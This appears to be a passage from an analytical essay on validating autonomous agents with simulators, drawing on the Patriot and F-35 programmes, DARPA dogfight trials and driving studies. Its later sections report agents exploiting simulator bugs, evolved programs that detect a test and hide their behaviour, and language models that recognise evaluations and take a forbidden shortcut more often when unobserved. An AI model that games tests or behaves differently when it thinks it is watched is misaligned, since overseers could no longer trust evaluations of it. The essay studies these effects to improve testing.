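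The F-35 program suggests that, with enough time and flight data, testers can build a simulator that an independent office accepts for conditions no test range can provide. But that acceptance rests on comparing the simulator with flight data from easier conditions. Only combat against a major military power could show whether the simulator is accurate in the harder ones.

### The Patriot's clock in 1991

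On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the area but did not fire. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, like one third in decimal. The computer stored only 24 bits, so its value was slightly too small, and it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tenth it counted. The total error after *h* hours of continuous running was therefore

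36,000 × *h* × 0.000000095 seconds

After eight hours, the error was about 0.03 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its error was about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time. The radar detected the missile, but the computer then looked for it in the wrong part of the sky and dropped it as a false alarm.

The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and expected batteries to move often, running for only a few hours at a time. Trials of that length would have shown a nearly accurate clock, no matter how many were run. A simulator validated against those trials could have matched them all and still failed to show how far the clock would drift by the hundredth hour.

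This failure came more from not testing the full range of operating conditions than from a limit of simulation. If testers had run the software in a simulator with the clock set 100 hours ahead, they would have found the fault in minutes. An automated search for failures would also have worked well, because the error grew steadily with running time and would have led an optimizer toward longer runs. But someone first had to include running time among the conditions to vary.

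Live use revealed the problem two weeks before the attack, when Israeli users gave the Army data showing that their Patriots lost accuracy after running for eight hours. Army officials doubted that other users ran their batteries for that long, but they corrected the software within days. They also warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

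### Friendly fire in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. One battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and another classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every missile.

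The risk that US Patriot units posed to friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq looks very different when measured per engagement than per flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports 11 engagements by these units. Two were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. Per allied flight, the rate was only about one in 20,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such shootdown, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights in similar conditions, more than the entire invasion provided.

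The Army could have known about the danger before any shootdown, because it already had evidence of two faults that could cause one. One was in the equipment for telling friend from foe, which sends an aircraft a coded radio query and expects a coded reply. The system then in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly in Iraq. The Defense Science Board noted that it had performed just as badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

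The other fault was in the Patriot's own software. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the system sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Testers could see these errors long before anyone died because misclassifications are much more common than fatal ones. This is the best evidence for testing in the Patriot's history, because the tests identified one of the errors that led to shootdowns, even though they couldn't have measured the rate of shootdowns.

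### Why the Army did not fix known faults

Software upgrades did not fully correct the classification errors found in those tests, and the crews' training and tactics did not account for them. Hawley blames this partly on the Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, which encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The developers kept looking for technical solutions and assumed, without testing the assumption, that crews would catch the computer's mistakes in the meantime.

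The assumption was poor because the crews had little time and the wrong training. In the Tornado incident, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. An Army board of inquiry criticized the crews' training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment, and commanders often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers. The software ran largely automatically, and crews learned to trust it. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but not when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

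The human problems persisted partly because evaluators failed to detect them. As engineers automated more of the system, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but the Army's specialists in human performance kept evaluating displays and controls and collecting questionnaires. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of their reports and found no discussion of whether crews could supervise the software effectively. Some of the problems appeared in test results, but evaluators usually described them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, and the Army never fixed most of them.

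The table separates what people knew before each failure from what they did about it.

| Problem | What people knew beforehand | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Clock error, 1991 | Live data from Israel showed a loss of accuracy | Corrected the software, but it arrived a day late |
| Friend-or-foe equipment, 2003 | Many exercises had shown poor performance | No adequate repair |
| Misclassified aircraft, 2003 | Operational tests had shown errors | Incomplete repair, and crews had no effective warning |
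| Crews' ability to supervise the software, 2003 | Some signs in test results, but no evaluation of the underlying problem | Treated the signs as training issues |

Better simulators would have helped most with the clock and the crews. The Army already had evidence of the other two faults, and a more realistic simulator would only have added to it.

This was partly because nobody had the authority to require every kind of fix. The program manager had to submit a plan to correct any equipment fault that a test revealed, and an independent evaluator tracked the work. But when a test revealed poor training or tactics, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but could not require them to respond.

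After the war, the Army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the problems from 2003, and Hawley's team helped test it in 2006. Friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The testers rewrote some events because the crews had not reached the standard the test required. Even so, Hawley's team came under great pressure to support a conditional release, with a promise to fix the problems later.

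These cases are a biased sample, because investigators study faults that killed people, while faults that testers find and engineers fix are only logged in a database. The F-35 program had 941 open deficiencies when its main development phase ended in April 2018. It still had 871 in October 2020 because testers kept finding new ones, but the number in the most serious category had fallen from 102 to 10. Testers find many faults and engineers fix many of the worst, but we can't tell from this history what fraction testers catch.

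### Missile defense models and live surprises

In 2010, seven years after the 2003 shootdowns, the Army completed an operational test of a later version of the Patriot software, using simulators that connected real Patriot equipment to artificial targets. DOT&E was still asking the Army to add friend-or-foe systems to the simulators, so they were poorly suited to studying one of the main causes of the shootdowns.

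DOT&E also couldn't determine how well the whole system performed against aircraft or cruise missiles, because the program office hadn't run the simulations needed to estimate how often an interceptor would destroy them. For some other targets, there was no data on the interceptors' lethality. DOT&E again found that the system had become too complex for its operators' skills and training.

Five live flight tests from the same period show what the real equipment added. In one, both interceptors performed as the testers had predicted. Each of the other four included a surprise:

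- An electrical fault in the ground radar made an interceptor miss by more than expected, although it still hit the target.
- The system lost track of a target just after the first planned intercept, so the testers couldn't examine how it chose its next shot.
- An interceptor's seeker reset itself, and the missile failed to launch.
- A fault in a fuze caused an interceptor to destroy itself before it reached the target.

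The testers still achieved most of their aims, often because they had launched a second interceptor. A simulator would produce these faults only if its builders had included electrical arcs, seeker resets and faulty fuzes. A model can predict the path of a working missile very accurately without predicting launch failures.

The national missile defense program tries to hit warheads in space, and each intercept test uses up an interceptor and a target, so live data accumulates slowly. In one of its annual reviews, DOT&E wrote that the agency in charge of the program lacked accredited models for assessing performance, which limited DOT&E's use of simulation in its quantitative evaluations. DOT&E said it had reported this limitation every year since fiscal year 2010.

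That review also described a flight test of new thrusters for the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the warhead. The thrusters worked, but the test revealed an unrelated fault elsewhere in the vehicle. Finding faults that testers weren't looking for is an advantage of testing the whole system live.

DOT&E followed its own rule and did not rely on numbers from unaccredited models. But withholding accreditation did not keep the weapon out of service, and interceptors stood on alert in Alaska and California throughout those years.

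### Which lessons apply to learned agents

The case for tying accreditation to one version of the software is stronger for learned agents than for the F-35. When programmers change the F-35's software, testers can start by checking the functions that changed, but retraining a learned agent doesn't give testers a list of what changed.

The Patriot's history also supports recording the errors that precede a disaster as well as the disaster. For a learned air-defense agent, testers could count wrong classifications. This works less well for reward hacking, because a new strategy may not involve any of the errors they count.

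The failures to act apply almost unchanged to learned agents, since they were failures of organizations. Developers of these agents will also face deadlines and be able to promise a later fix. They will also be tempted to retrain the agent on the tests it failed and treat its next pass as a repair. The Patriot's developers could trace the clock error to a single number in the code and calculate its effect after any number of hours of operation. Developers can seldom explain a neural network's faults so clearly, so they will often have less evidence that a fault is gone.

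These programs provide the least evidence about strategies that an agent invents. The Patriot's software did not learn from the simulators that tested it, so leaving out friend-or-foe replies created a gap in the test but did not change the software's rules for classifying aircraft. An agent trained in such a simulator would get no reward for checking for a reply, and it could learn to fire without checking.

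## How simulator errors hide misbehavior or create it

An agent that fires without checking for a friend-or-foe reply looks harmless in a simulator with no friendly aircraft. Testers usually miss misbehavior because the agent's strategy depends on something the simulator lacks. The missing element can be an object, such as the communication tower in Hamilton's story, or a person, such as a deckhand the Navy's drone could hit on a real deck. It can also be a delay or a sensor fault. Testers won't see that a controller overshoots when position reports arrive late, or dives when an altimeter freezes, if the simulator never produces those conditions.

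A simulator can hide misbehavior by stopping too early. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller trained in simulation to steer a small aircraft into a moving target. Each simulated engagement ended when the interceptor reached the target, so no run showed what the controller would do next. In three of six engagements flown with a real aircraft against a stationary virtual target, the aircraft passed through the target and then maneuvered aggressively to get it back in view. Timing also caused trouble, because the policy had trained on 40 to 50 position updates per second but the aircraft received only 10 to 20 in earlier flights.

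Spurious misbehavior usually comes from something that the simulator contains but gets wrong, such as a bug in its physics or its scoring.

### Physics exploits

The best collection of such bugs is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which presents 32 accounts by researchers whose own programs surprised them. In digital evolution, a program copies and varies candidate designs and keeps the ones that score highest. In one account, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. The simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors at high ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which turned the errors into free energy and let them swim at impossible speeds.

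In another account, a simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their undersides then sank into the floor between steps, and the simulator applied a corrective force to push them back out. This force made the robots vibrate across the floor, whereas a real robot of the same design would have stayed where it was.

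A flaw of this kind can also hide a dangerous failure. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it higher when it put less stress on the plane and pilot. The software earned nearly perfect scores almost at once by applying a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. On a real carrier, the software would have torn the aircraft apart, but a tester who saw only the scores would have recommended it.

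Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the accounts can't show how common exploits are. One of them does show that fixing one flaw in a simulator may not be enough. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

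### Why optimization makes both errors worse

Suppose a simulator is wrong in one state out of 10,000. Testers who sample states at random will see the error in about 0.01 percent of their samples and may reasonably call the simulator accurate. But if the error increases the agent's reward, training will teach the agent to go to that state on every run and stay there, so the simulator will be wrong for most of each run.

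Developers can cause the same problem without a clever agent by choosing the highest-scoring of many policies. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in the real world, and the simulator scores each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring policy will win because of its error, and the simulator will overrate it by about 16 points on average. With only 10 policies, it would overrate the winner by about 8 points, so searching through more policies makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

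The effect of an error also depends on whether it makes the simulator too generous or too harsh to the agent. Training pushes an agent toward states where the simulator is too generous and away from states where it is too harsh. Generous errors can hide failures, as Feldt's overflow did, or reward tricks that work only in the simulator. A failure search has the opposite bias. It scores well when the agent fails, so it favors states where the simulator is too harsh and produces false alarms. Testers who train an agent and search for its failures in the same simulator can easily get both kinds of error.

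### How far a small error can spread

A small simulator error at each step can change the result of a whole run. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose after a certain action the real drone stays on course with probability 0.990 and drifts with probability 0.010, while the simulator gives 0.991 and 0.009. The distance between the two distributions is 0.001.

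The distance also equals 1 minus the overlap. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, which here is 0.990 + 0.009 = 0.999, so the distance is 0.001.

Now run one fixed policy in the simulator and in the world, from the same starting state. Assume that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the distance between the simulated and the real next step is at most *e*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound by keeping track of the overlap:

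- Before the first step, the two distributions are identical and the overlap is 1.
- Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − *e* of the overlap that was left.
- After *T* steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − *e*)^*T*.

Lobel and Parr state this for the state that the agent is in after *T* steps. If the state includes a record of everything that has happened, the result also covers events such as "the drone hit something at some point in the run". The probabilities of any event can differ by no more than 1 minus the overlap, so

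|*P*(event in the world) − *P*(event in the simulator)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095. If testers see no failures in ten million simulated runs, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate in the simulator below one in three million. But this argument still allows a real failure rate of about 9.5 percent, and more simulated runs would not lower that figure.

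The table gives the largest possible difference for other values. The last column is for a five-minute dogfight in which the agent acts 50 times per second.

| Distance per step (*e*) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 78% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

These figures are worst cases. The real failure rate reaches the limit only if every difference between the simulator and the world leads to a failure that the simulator never shows. This can happen. If a real camera has a 0.001 chance of breaking at each step, a broken camera always causes a crash, and simulated cameras never break, then 9.5 percent of real 100-step runs will crash and no simulated run will. Lobel and Parr use a similar example to prove that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.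 Usually, though, a controller can correct for a small difference, such as by steering a drone back when a real gust pushes it slightly farther than a simulated one would.

The distance can also greatly exaggerate an error. A simulator that always placed the drone one millimeter too far to the left might have no overlap with reality. Then *e* would be 1 and the bound would allow any difference, even though the landings would hardly change.

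Nobody knows *e*, because it has to hold in every state the policy can reach, and live data covers only some of them. The bound is therefore more useful as a warning than as a calculation. A simulator that is right 99.9 percent of the time at each step would look excellent in a validation report, but can still leave room for a serious failure rate over a whole run.

### Telling a simulated run from a real one

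The same distance limits how well anyone can tell the simulator from the world. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an observer sees a simulated run or a real one. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) restates a standard result that the best possible observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½ × (the distance between the two kinds of run). If the distance is 0.095, that observer is right 54.8 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

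The limit also applies to the agent if *e* includes differences in what the agent's sensors report, because the agent learns no more from a run than an observer who sees all of it. A more accurate simulator therefore also gives the agent less evidence that it is being tested, which matters if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

But even when the average is low, an observer can recognize a few runs with certainty. In the camera example, an observer who sees the camera fail knows immediately that the run is real. An agent that misbehaved only after seeing the camera fail would never misbehave in the simulator but would do so in 9.5 percent of real runs.

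### Dogfights with perfect information

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of a contest in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five fights. It won mostly by shooting as the two aircraft first flew toward each other, and the pilot survived those early passes only in the last fight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organizers' account.

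Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the simulator from the side of the team that came second. It gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. The guns fired no bullets. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees across, that stretched from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

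(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

so an agent did damage five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500. The simulator's own reward counted only the damage dealt.

With a cone that narrow, an error of just over one degree in the opponent's bearing would make an otherwise perfectly centered shot miss. DeMay and colleagues attributed Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front, and listed perfect information as one of the contest's unrealistic features. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* adds that exact information let the agent exploit its fine control of the aircraft. It also notes that the pilot sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and didn't feel the forces of the turns.

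The 5–0 score is good evidence that an agent can outfly a pilot under those rules, but much weaker evidence about a fight with real sensors, because the winning tactic may have depended on data that no fighter aircraft has. The contest also couldn't show what an agent would do after losing track of its opponent, since that never happened in the simulator.

### What changed in the air

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A. It is a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified so that software can fly it, with a safety pilot on board to take over. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams had to test their agents in software simulations and then with real hardware connected to a simulator before the agents could fly the aircraft.

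In December 2022, agents from four organizations flew the X-62A aircraft with simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In September 2023, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour.

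The agents' information about the opponent was no longer perfect, but it was close. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies Up Close* explains that both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions and movements over a data link. The data contained some noise, but a real enemy would not share it at all. Even with this help, Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, who would not say which aircraft won, described "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments".

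*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Some of these changes may have added functions or prepared for the next test, so we can infer little about the simulator from the total. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a more informative change. In early flights, pilots noticed that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, and the engineers added this limit to the agent's training. The company says the agent flew more precisely and safely in the next tests.

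Pilots who knew what a safe approach looks like saw this fault from the cockpit, without needing a crash or a failed mission to reveal it. In a simulator that rewarded only damage, rushing in would have raised the score.

The safety pilots never had to switch off the agents during the dogfights. This suggests that simulation had prepared the agents fairly well for supervised flight. But the program made only 21 flights and kept changing the software, so its safety record is weak evidence about rare failures.

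The Air Force Test Center reports that by 2026, agents on the X-62A had used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. An agent that relies on its own sensor can lose its target, so this removes the biggest omission of 2020.

### Whether simulated failures recur

The dogfight reports describe differences but don't count them. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares the same tests in a simulator and on a real vehicle, so it shows which failures occurred in both.

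The researchers tested two driving systems on a small model car that drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. One was a neural network that had learned to steer from camera images of real laps. The other was conventional software that detected obstacles with a laser range sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

Each system drove in up to four setups. The first was entirely real, and the second was entirely simulated. In the third, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and software added virtual obstacles to what they detected. The table shows the number of failed runs.

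| Track | Driving system | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Conventional software | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Conventional software | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
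| Unfamiliar room | Conventional software | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The full simulation reproduced none of the seven real failures, and all five failures it produced were false alarms. Both kinds of error occurred on the hard track, where a tester who relied on the simulator would have rejected the system that worked and approved the one that failed half the time.

The experiment was small, with one model car, three layouts and three to eight runs of each kind, so these proportions don't carry over to other vehicles. It may also understate the problem, because neither system had trained in the simulator, so neither had learned to exploit it.

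The researchers also found out why the conventional software failed. They repeated the test on the hard track but gave the planner the obstacles' true positions instead of letting it detect them. The real and simulated cars then both completed all eight runs. The failures had come from the range sensor's detections, which were too clean in the simulator.

The simulated car's motion also had large errors. With the same throttle, it traveled 30 percent farther than the real car, and its left turns were 45 percent too tight. These errors affected the results less than the sensor data did, so testers who started with the largest physical errors would have fixed the motion before the sensor data.

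*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers at several driving companies said a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing how it sees. They also said that evidence from simulation doesn't always transfer to the vehicle.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 took measurements in more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behavior, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Most of the studies (179) proposed a way to narrow the gap, but 15 of those did not properly evaluate whether it worked.

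### Varying the simulator at random

One common remedy is domain randomization, in which developers randomly change the simulator's settings between runs. They might vary the drone's weight, its control delay and the friction of the deck. The policy then has to work across the whole range of settings.

Randomizing the simulator's parameters mainly reduces spurious misbehavior. Suppose a trick earns 50 points when the simulated friction has a certain value and loses 10 points otherwise. In a simulator fixed at that value, the agent gains 50 points on every run and will learn the trick. If randomization makes the trick work on only one run in ten, it earns 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4 points on average, and training will discourage it. Randomization doesn't help with a flaw shared by every version of the simulator. Sims's swimmers would have gained energy from the faulty calculation of motion at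 any water density.

Randomization can also reveal missed misbehavior, but only if the true value lies inside the range. The real model car turned left with a radius of 1.79 meters, while the simulated one had a radius of about 0.98. Testers who varied the simulated radius by 20 percent either way would not have come close to the real value. A much wider range would have included it, but also cars that don't exist, and some of their failures would have been false alarms. Varying a simulator's parameters also can't add something the simulator leaves out, so the Navy could not discover that the landing gear breaks by varying its weight.

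In a 2025 project called Have Remy, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomized simulations and then flew them on the X-62A, according to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin told The Aviationist (2026) that its engineers used what they learned in flight to update the agents and tested the updates within hours, confident that the system would perform as expected. The project was a demonstration without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much the randomization contributed.

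### Connecting real hardware

Testers can also replace parts of the simulator with real hardware, which engineers call hardware in the loop. It is the most common remedy in the studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 56 of the 179. A real part has its own delays, faults and limits, including ones that nobody thought to model, so this remedy can reduce both errors, but only when they come from the part that testers replaced.

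The model car's results depended on which parts were simulated. Using the real car with simulated sensors corrected its motion almost completely, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the hard track. The conventional software failed two of its eight runs, closer to the four real-world failures, but at a different obstacle. Mixed reality, which kept the real sensors, produced the same number of failures as the real world in every case. The conventional software also hit obstacles at the same place as in the real world, although it left the lane at slightly different points.

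A real car or aircraft runs in real time, so testers can't use it for the millions of runs that make simulation attractive. They can use it to repeat a few hundred of the simulated runs, including successes as well as failures. If they repeat only the failures, they will find false alarms but not the misbehavior that the simulation missed.

### Learned world models

Programmers who build a simulator by hand leave out whatever they don't think of. Some roboticists now train a simulator on recordings instead. This simulator, called a world model, is a neural network that takes a camera image and an action and generates a prediction of the next image. Testers can run a robot's policy in the world model by giving the policy each generated image as its next observation. A second AI model then judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

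*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that testing policies in a world model ranked them in the right order, although realistic contact between the robot and objects was still difficult to generate. Later systems match real results closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores over eight policies, and the evaluation took only 100 hours on one type of high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies, all evaluated on the same 90 sessions. In that test, the world model received the policies' recorded actions, so the test measured how well it predicted their consequences but not how the policies would react to generated images.

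Correlations this high are very useful for choosing the best policy, but they don't show that the same failures occur in the real world and the world model. Suppose three policies fail on 40, 20 and 10 percent of real tasks, and the world model predicts 20, 10 and 5 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the world model predicts only half as many failures as actually occur. Even if the rates matched exactly, a policy could fail on 30 of 100 tasks in the real world and on a different 30 in the world model.

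Simulator errors may tend to make robots look more reliable than they are. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulator and real-robot scores correlated strongly on four tasks, but the simulator scores were slightly higher. The researchers reasonably say that developers can still pick good candidates despite this gap. But anyone who needs to know how often a robot fails has reason to expect more failures than the simulator shows.

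World models can help tests catch misbehavior caused by ordinary effects that nobody programmed, such as reflections or soft materials, provided that the recordings include them. They can't supply a rare event that the cameras never recorded. They also create a new source of spurious behavior, because a network may generate an impossible image when a policy does something unfamiliar. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The correlations above all come from small sets of existing policies, none of which had trained against the world model and had a chance to find its weak points.

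### Checking in a second simulator

Replaying a suspicious run in an independently built simulator is a good way to detect physics exploits. A creature that swims by exploiting one simulator's rounding errors probably won't be able to swim in another that calculates motion differently.

Simulators disagree often enough that comparing them is worthwhile. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and the results also differed from reality. They also note that some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice. Testers should therefore repeat a run several times in each simulator before they attribute a difference between simulators to the physics.

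A second simulator's effect on missed misbehavior depends on how testers combine the results. Suppose that each simulator reveals 70 percent of real failures and gives false alarms in 20 percent of safe situations, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real failures found | False alarms in safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| Use one simulator | 70% | 20% |
| Count a failure only if both show it | 49% | 4% |
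| Count a failure if either shows it | 91% | 36% |

Requiring both simulators to show a failure removes most of the false alarms but also discards real failures. Accepting a failure from either one finds more real failures but also produces more false alarms. Real simulators will do worse than those in the table because their errors are not independent. The people who build them read the same textbooks and tend to leave out the same things, much as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made mistakes on the same inputs. If neither simulator models breakable landing gear, the two-meter drop will look safe in both.

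Testers can reduce this tradeoff by using the second simulator to prioritize failures rather than discard them. Engineers can start work immediately on failures that appear in both simulators. A failure that appears in only one needs a simple physical test before anyone dismisses it as a simulator bug.

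## Whether agents act differently when they recognize a test

An agent can pass in two accurate simulators and still misbehave in the world if it can tell that both are simulators and acts differently because of it. The newest measurements suggest that the most capable language models sometimes do both. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

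The same week, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model's general-release version, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, and in 7 percent when an added sentence told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior.

Results like these mix three claims that need separate evidence: that a model can tell a test from real use when asked, that it represents the difference while acting, and that it behaves differently as a result. Test recognition, which AI researchers usually call evaluation awareness, doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. A learner driver may think about the examiner for the whole test and still drive as usual.

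### Changed conduct without intent

An agent can behave differently in a test without planning to or knowing what a test is. Lehman and colleagues include an account by Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and performing certain tasks let them run their code and replicate faster. Ofria wanted to keep the replication rate from improving, so the system paused at every mutation and measured the mutant's rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

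Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating, so the test never detected their faster replication.

Selection alone can explain why agents act differently in a test. One system deleted any mutant that replicated faster everywhere but kept a mutant that did so everywhere except in the test. Developers apply a similar filter when they discard or retrain every agent that fails a fixed set of tests.

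Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test without having to recognize it. Ten independent tests of each mutant would have cut that chance to about one in a thousand. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that out-replicated its ancestors.

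Software written by people has also behaved differently during tests, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software only followed a rule, though people at the company intended the deception. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

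### Telling a test from real use

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, the model answered up to five questions about where the transcript came from, such as whether the session met a practical need or assessed a model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

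The researchers summarized each model's performance as the chance that it would score a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Results this high mean that current tests are far from indistinguishable from real sessions.

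Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark of this kind in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best score among nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools. The two benchmarks use different transcripts, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognize tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

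Li and colleagues' study shows that measurements of whether models recognize a test can easily mislead, because scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. All the models they compared rated real sessions with Claude models as more like real use than real sessions with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A benchmark whose real sessions came mostly from one company's models would therefore partly measure whether models recognize a writing style. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages.

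The wording of the question also matters. On two benchmarks made of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the session, but it answered "test" at least 89 percent of the time when asked where the same session came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can reuse a task that somebody once needed done. But a researcher who asked only one question would have reported either almost no recognition or almost complete recognition.

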